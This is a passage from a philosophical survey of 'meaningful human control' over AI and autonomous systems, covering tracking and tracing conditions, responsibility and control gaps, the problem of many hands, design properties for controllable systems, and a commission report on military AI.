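Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

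Later work on the framework has mostly concerned motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp's main example is Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019). *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* arranges a driver's reasons on a scale from the immediate to the remote. A car might steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and ultimately do well at work. Veluwenkamp thinks these are the wrong kind of reason. A drug addict responds very well to his desire for the drug but cannot respond to the good reasons he has to stop, so Fischer and Ravizza would say that he lacks control. If the tracking condition is appealing because it draws on their theory, it has to concern normative reasons too.

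This is a problem for the case of the unlawful attack. The commander's hope of an advantage moved her to attack but did not justify the attack, so a weapon that serves this hope seems to fail the tracking condition on Veluwenkamp's reading. A defender of the 2018 paper could reply that the system includes the commander, who was able to recognise what the law required and call off the attack. Fischer and Ravizza require only this ability for responsibility. If they required people to act on good reasons, no wrongdoer would be responsible. But the paper instead says that the weapon responds to the commander's own wrong reasons, which are reasons in the motivating sense.

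Normative reasons also make it harder to say who is in control. According to classical utilitarianism and many similar theories, moral reasons are the same for everyone. If a fact gives the operator of a car a reason to make it brake, it gives the designer the same reason, so we could not tell from the car's response to that reason which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp suggests that supporters of the framework could reject such moral theories, return to motivating reasons and find another justification for using them, or decide who is responsible using only the tracing condition.

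He prefers the last option, and the 2018 paper would lose little by adopting it. The passages he quotes to show that tracking helps assign responsibility come from other papers on the framework, and the 2018 paper already uses tracing to link an outcome to a person.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should respond only to good reasons. A gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund, has no good reason to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. Kozlovski's larger point is that good reasons often don't settle a choice. When two patients need the same organ, the reasons may not establish that one of them should have it, or that their claims are equal. A system that recommends one patient could have recommended the other just as reasonably, so requiring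 it to track the relevant reasons does not determine which patient it should recommend.

### Responsibility gaps or control gaps?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent, developing a position from their *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They define a gap as a case in which a machine does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which means there can be no gap.

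They think that when there appears to be a responsibility gap, either the harm is an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or the blame belongs to someone who acted earlier, like a saboteur who tampered with a car that later crashed. People overlook this partly because they imagine a human in the machine's place and ask how much blame that human would deserve. A machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and we do not think there is a responsibility gap when a young child causes harm.

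Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps. A machine has a control gap when it lacks the control needed to keep the risk it poses to others morally acceptable. The gap can exist before anything goes wrong. A drunk driver has one even if she gets home safely, whereas a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not. The people who design, build and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks liken to van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility. Meaningful human control is one way to close them. The others are making the machine a full moral agent, adding safety barriers, and restricting the circumstances in which it operates.

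The charge of incoherence depends on their definition of a responsibility gap. If it is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible, the idea is not contradictory, and Sparrow can still argue that it is wrong to fight wars in a way that produces such harms. But the idea of a control gap is more useful to designers, because they can look for excessive risk before an accident. It also fits the case of the programmers and the commanders, since a weapon that its users overrate is too dangerous to deploy, regardless of who is to blame for their overrating it.

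But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that a control gap in a machine is due to a failure by the people behind it. This seems too strong, because a machine could carry an unacceptable risk that even a careful engineer could not have discovered. That would be a control gap with nobody to blame, which looks much like what other philosophers call a responsibility gap.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes to replace the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names recall two concerns in his 2022 paper: someone may be responsible for a harm although nobody can find out who, and control may lie with the wrong person even if somebody is always responsible. The tracing condition helps with the first, since it requires designers to make it possible to trace an outcome back to a human. It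 does less to ensure that the right person has control, because one suitably informed person anywhere in the chain satisfies it, and she might be an engineer with no say in how the system is used.

### Can anyone understand a learned model well enough?

Tracing requires somebody who understands, or could come to understand, what the system can do. Yet the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to understand, as Kiener notes in *AI and Responsibility*. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that many systems are hard even for their designers to understand fully. Kozlovski points out that the framework doesn't specify whether "understand" means knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic.

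The 2018 paper requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, which people can have without knowing how the system works inside. If it required knowledge of the inner workings, few systems built on deep neural networks would pass. The experienced crew can use the faulty fuel gauge safely without knowing why it reads too high. People also have limited insight into themselves. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite evidence from the cognitive sciences that people face very similar problems in knowing what they are doing and controlling it. If responsibility required full insight into the process behind an action, people would often not be responsible for what they do, even when no machine is involved.

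The less demanding reading also has a weakness, because a learned model's errors may be less regular than the gauge's. Someone who tested the wolf classifier only on pictures like those it had learned from would have found no mistakes and thought she understood its capabilities. She would have discovered the fault only by trying a husky in the snow, and she had little reason to do that unless she already suspected that the classifier was relying on the background. An explanation of how the model reached its answers could have prompted that suspicion, so explanations can help with tracing.

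Kozlovski discusses Baum and colleagues' case of a manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system. Unknown to him, the system is biased against Black women. He cannot see the basis for its advice and has good reason to trust it, and Kozlovski accepts that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. But someone other than Herbert can meet the tracing condition. The developers or the accrediting body could have compared how often the system rejected different groups of applicants, even without being able to interpret the model. If they also knew they would have to answer for the results, they meet the condition.

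An opaque model can therefore still meet the tracing condition. Tracing is harder when no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. Even then, someone may have known that the system was untried in a particular setting, and she can answer for using it there. If nobody had even that warning, the system was outside meaningful human control on the 2018 account, and nobody could have known in advance that it was.

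Abbink and colleagues warn that human control "should not be overrated". Relaxing it does not necessarily lead to malfunctions or responsibility gaps, and it can make people safer, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk. They want to balance the reasons for human control against the reasons for giving AI systems more autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that greater autonomy can and should go together with human control, which suggests that the two need not be traded off. The positions are compatible if Abbink and colleagues use "control" to mean intervening in what a machine does, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use it to mean standing in the right relation to the machine. Abbink and colleagues say that the precise meaning of meaningful human control is still an open question, and that their handbook does not try to settle on one definition.

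## How can responsibility be kept when many people share the work?

In a large organisation, it can be hard to find the one informed person the tracing condition requires, because many people each do a small part of the work. Suppose a warning system on an aircraft fails. The supplier delivered what the contract specified, the engineer who wrote the specification relied on an old test, and the inspector checked everything on her list, which did not include the faulty part. Each contributed to the failure, but none seems to have done enough to deserve the blame for a crash. This is another case of the problem of many hands, in which either nobody is to blame for the whole outcome or outsiders cannot work out who is.

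In *Meaningful human control* (2022), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues describe a further "problem of many things". Sensors, processors and AI programs also influence one another, which makes it even harder to trace an accident back to a human decision. Van den Hoven is one of the paper's thirteen authors.

### The pilot and the collision avoidance system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot to show how responsibility can move between people. Modern airliners have a system that detects dangerously close aircraft, coordinates with them and makes the plane swerve to safety. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to it. She can override it, and rules set out when this is justified, for instance when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

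The pilot has to meet her meta-task responsibility before she flies, by checking whether her working environment will allow her to do what she ought to do, or by having others inspect it for her. If she could have done this but did not, and is then "locked-in" to a system that prevents her from avoiding a collision, others may hold her responsible because the outcome traces back to the check she missed.

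But no pilot can check everything, so she has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. They have what the paper calls a second-order responsibility to enable her to fulfil her own. If she did all she reasonably could and a mechanic neglected the maintenance, the blame passes to the mechanic. The designers can also be to blame if they did not properly understand the system they built.

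The paper borrows a case from moral philosophy to show how responsibility can lie with someone earlier in the chain of events. A captain orders a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Jim has only terrible options because the captain arranged them, so the captain bears the responsibility. Designers seldom mean any harm, but they too decide in advance which options another person will have.

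Designers therefore have a duty to users. If a pilot is responsible for checking her system, the people who build it must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not spell out what this involves. Presumably it means telling pilots clearly when the system is unreliable and what happens if they override it, which would help them more than the source code would.

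The example works well when one person earlier in the chain has plainly failed. It is less helpful when the inspector can say, like the pilot, that she had to rely on someone else's test, and the tester can say the same about the manufacturer. Moving blame back along the chain then leads back to the problem of many hands.

### Does each employee have to check?

Rooksby objected to the 1998 version of this duty because it falls on every individual in an organisation. She begins with a man who has to feed his dog and takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. Some of his meta-task responsibilities concern himself, such as keeping Saturdays free and knowing which bus to catch, while others concern the world, such as whether the butcher will have any meat. She thinks the second kind can require only reasonable steps, even for someone acting alone.

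The second kind of duty grows enormously in an organisation. An employee would have to see to it that her equipment works, that the colleagues she relies on are doing their jobs without causing harm, and that the people those colleagues rely on are doing so too. Rooksby argues that this duty belongs first to the group. When people take on a task together and one of them cannot do her part, the rest must see that it gets done, but no particular member has to do the extra work until they decide who will. The group can likewise appoint a supervisor or commission an independent assessment to do the checking, and then each member does not need to repeat it.

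Rooksby concedes that her argument is most plausible for equals who decide together how to share their work. It may be less plausible where only some members decide, or where jobs exist independently of the people who fill them. Most airlines and police forces are organized this way, so the argument is least secure for the workplaces that prompted the debate.

She also concedes that giving the duty to the group may leave "no obvious candidate to hold answerable for a disaster", but calls this a different sort of problem. This is the problem of many hands, and solving it requires assigning the checks to particular people rather than leaving the duty with the group. If an organisation never assigns them, the managers who had the power to do so can answer for that omission, even if no single employee can answer for the missing check.

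Rooksby's practical objections are stronger. Ordinary staff cannot find software errors, and even the designers of a complex system cannot guarantee that it has none. An employee could hire an expert to look for errors, but she could not judge the expert's work, and it is unclear what her check would add to one her employer had already commissioned.

Junior staff face another difficulty, because information systems pass on what people have entered as well as what the computer has calculated. A clerk who sees a false figure may be unable to tell whether it came from a bug or from a manager who falsified it. If she has a duty to make sure her information is accurate, she must police her superiors. Rooksby concludes that we cannot automatically hold people responsible for failing in this duty, since fulfilling it may be impossible.

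She would instead have organisations assign the duty according to what works best and what is fair, which in some workplaces may still mean giving it to everyone. Employees given the duty need extra time for it, and everyone who works with these systems needs better training. For employees who notice that the organisation has neglected its checks, she suggests internal ombudsmen, "open door policies" and anonymous complaints centres, which she takes from Mark Bovens's work on complex organisations.

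The duty of designers partly answers this. The 2018 paper already allows the pilot to have others inspect her system, so users need not each conduct their own audit. Designers can also make the remaining checks much easier. If the French police had been able to see how old a listing was and who had entered it, they would have needed no technical knowledge to doubt it. However, designers cannot show users errors that the designers themselves have not found. The clerk could see from a record of who entered a false figure that it came from her manager, but she would still need the ombudsman to protect her when she reported him.

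### Designing more than the machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think good engineering is enough either. They would design for human control at three levels, starting with the machine. An automated car should obey all the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. How responsive a machine has to be depends on where people use it. A robot in a hospital should arguably respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

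The second level is the machine's surroundings. If a car cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a city can build separate lanes to keep it away from them. The lanes keep the car out of situations it would handle badly, without changing the car itself. This involves even more people, since carmakers do not decide how cities use their roads.

The third level is social and institutional practice. In a car with assisted cruise control, engineers have to decide how to divide tasks between the computer and the driver. The division that seems best in theory may be too demanding for the driver, so somebody also has to find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to do their part when needed. If they are not, new forms of training and licensing may help. Without these, new liability rules would not be enough, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later argued too.

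### Four properties of a controllable system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something engineers could use. They came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, and arrived at four properties by thinking through possible solutions together. They illustrated these with two imaginary systems. One is a car that drives itself but needs constant supervision. The other scores job applicants on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice in recorded interviews, having learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews.

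The first property is that the system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and the AI stays within it. Carmakers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. For example, people can use a hammer as a weapon, but in most cases they ought not to.

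To define this domain, designers first describe the setting and find out which moral reasons matter to the people in it, by studying earlier cases and holding interviews and workshops. For the car, these reasons might include preventing accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. In hiring, an employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants may care about how they present themselves. Designers then have to keep the system within the domain's boundary. One model is aviation's flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot from giving commands that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits.

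A moral boundary is much harder to enforce than a limit on speed or height, because people disagree about where it lies and many of the relevant reasons cannot be measured. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will remain blurred and say that humans should decide when a system may depart from it. They also want people to be free to conclude that AI is unacceptable in some settings. An employer who learned that applicants had no fair way to present themselves to a scoring system could therefore reject the system altogether, however accurate it was.

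The second property is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. An automated car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while its software treats her as in control. A hiring system can fail less visibly if the concept of creativity it has learned differs from the employer's.

The third property concerns what we can fairly expect of each person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others a rule about three quantities:

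ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. Ability includes skill, time, information and tools. A driver cannot steer a car without a steering wheel, and a warning in the last second before a crash gives her little chance to prevent it.

The supervised car in their example seems to break this rule. The driver may take over at any moment, so she has full authority. But she does not have to keep her hands on the wheel, the car does not check whether she is alert, and the manufacturer advertises how much the car can do without her. After months of this, she may have stopped paying attention and lost some of her skill. The manufacturer cannot make her responsible for a crash just by giving her the right to intervene. A manager who signs off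 on every recommendation from the hiring system is in a similar position, although she usually has more time to look at the applications herself.

The rule should not excuse people who could have kept their abilities but neglected to, such as a driver who went to sleep. More seriously, it caps each person's responsibility without ensuring that someone else takes on the rest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can bear responsibility, so whatever the driver cannot fairly carry must go to designers, engineers or managers. If hundreds of these people each have authority over one small component, the rule may give each of them very little responsibility.

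Their fourth property is meant to help with this. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, even if the AI will carry it out. It should also be easy to trace any consequence back to the human decisions that led to it, which requires careful records of design, policy and use. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. Such records would help greatly when someone is to blame and outsiders cannot discover who, but less when they show many small decisions that were each reasonable.

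Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary, but not sufficient, for meaningful human control. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not specify how much of each a particular system needs.

### From the laboratory to the armed forces

Van den Hoven has also worked on how armed forces should apply ideas like these. In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) acts as its secretariat. Van den Hoven was one of the commission's seventeen commissioners and one of five on the drafting committee for its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. The report gives the views of the whole commission.

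The commission holds that people involved with a military AI system at different stages share responsibility for what it does, as individuals and as groups, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It says that under international law, a state is responsible for what its forces do with AI, even if an autonomous system influenced the decision. Soldiers can still be guilty of war crimes, but a court must establish their state of mind. Commanders are responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The commission warns against extending this doctrine to AI systems, because the doctrine depends on one human's authority over another. Companies have no direct liability under international law.

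Together, these rules leave room for a responsibility gap. Suppose an operator attacks civilians because a system wrongly identified them as soldiers, and she had good reason to trust it. She may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires, and her commander is not liable for the machine as he would be for a subordinate. The state must still answer for the attack, but perhaps no individual does.

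The commission's remedy is "responsibility by design", which means dealing with legal and ethical requirements from the earliest stage of development until the system's retirement. It wants risks identified early because the people who eventually use a system may be unable to correct its flaws. Its main recommendations for this process are:

- Map who is responsible for what at each stage, and keep records of training data, software changes, outputs and the points at which humans can intervene.
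- Report malfunctions and violations, and share the lessons between teams.
- Train commanders and operators to recognise errors and biases, including their own tendency to trust machines too much.
- Test AI as rigorously as other safety-critical equipment, and test it again after significant updates.
- Assess risks throughout the system's life, in proportion to the potential for harm.

These recommendations meet several of Rooksby's concerns. Someone has to assign the checks, and operators get training for their part in them. The commission also encourages secure channels for operators to report misuse and asks companies to let every member of a development team raise ethical concerns. A secure channel within the chain of command may still be a poor substitute for an independent ombudsman if the complaint is about the person at the top.

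One of the commission's guiding principles is harder to reconcile with the rest. It requires engineers to build AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Under the rule about ability and authority, this is fair only if the operators can really judge those decisions. But the commission fears that the speed and complexity of AI will leave humans approving decisions without scrutiny, and it says responsibility requires sufficient knowledge of the facts and consequences. The principle therefore makes more sense as an instruction to engineers than as a rule about whom to blame.

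The commission lists four techniques that could help, including keeping a system within a moral operational design domain. Another comes from *Design for Operator Contestability* (2025). In it, Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman return to their idea of defeaters and propose giving them to operators, who could then question or override an AI system's output. This would give operators some of the ability that their authority presupposes. The rule about overriding the collision avoidance system shows how this could work. A pilot who can see that the other plane is not following its own system's instructions has a specific reason to depart from hers. But the commission recommends contestability only "when operationally viable", and it may not be viable in the fastest engagements, where operators depend most on the system.

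The other techniques are to have humans set AI systems' goals and to have the systems flag "hard choices", in which no option is clearly better, for a human to decide. Flagging fails when a system does not detect a moral difficulty.

The commission wants a legally binding commitment that humans will decide whether to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It reports that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have made commitments of this kind. But it would also accept national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw.

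Most of these recommendations concern how to develop and use military AI responsibly. In a September 2026 essay, the political theorist Elke Schwarz asks whether current practice leads to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons compliant. The commission itself gives grounds for concern about current practice. It says that AI could in theory help armed forces obey the law, but that the evidence shows repeated failures to do so, including misclassifying civilians.

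Better compliance would not settle Schwarz's question. One possible benefit the commission sees is that AI could let armed forces achieve their objectives with fewer people and less exposure to danger. But a government that expects to lose fewer soldiers may also be more willing to start a war. Even if every attack in that war were lawful, and every decision traced back to someone who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, more people might die than if the weapons had never existed. The commission proposes a treaty to prevent military AI incidents, and points to the 1972 agreement that made accidental clashes between American and Soviet ships less likely. Such a treaty could reduce the risk of unintended wars, but it would not restrain a government from starting one deliberately.
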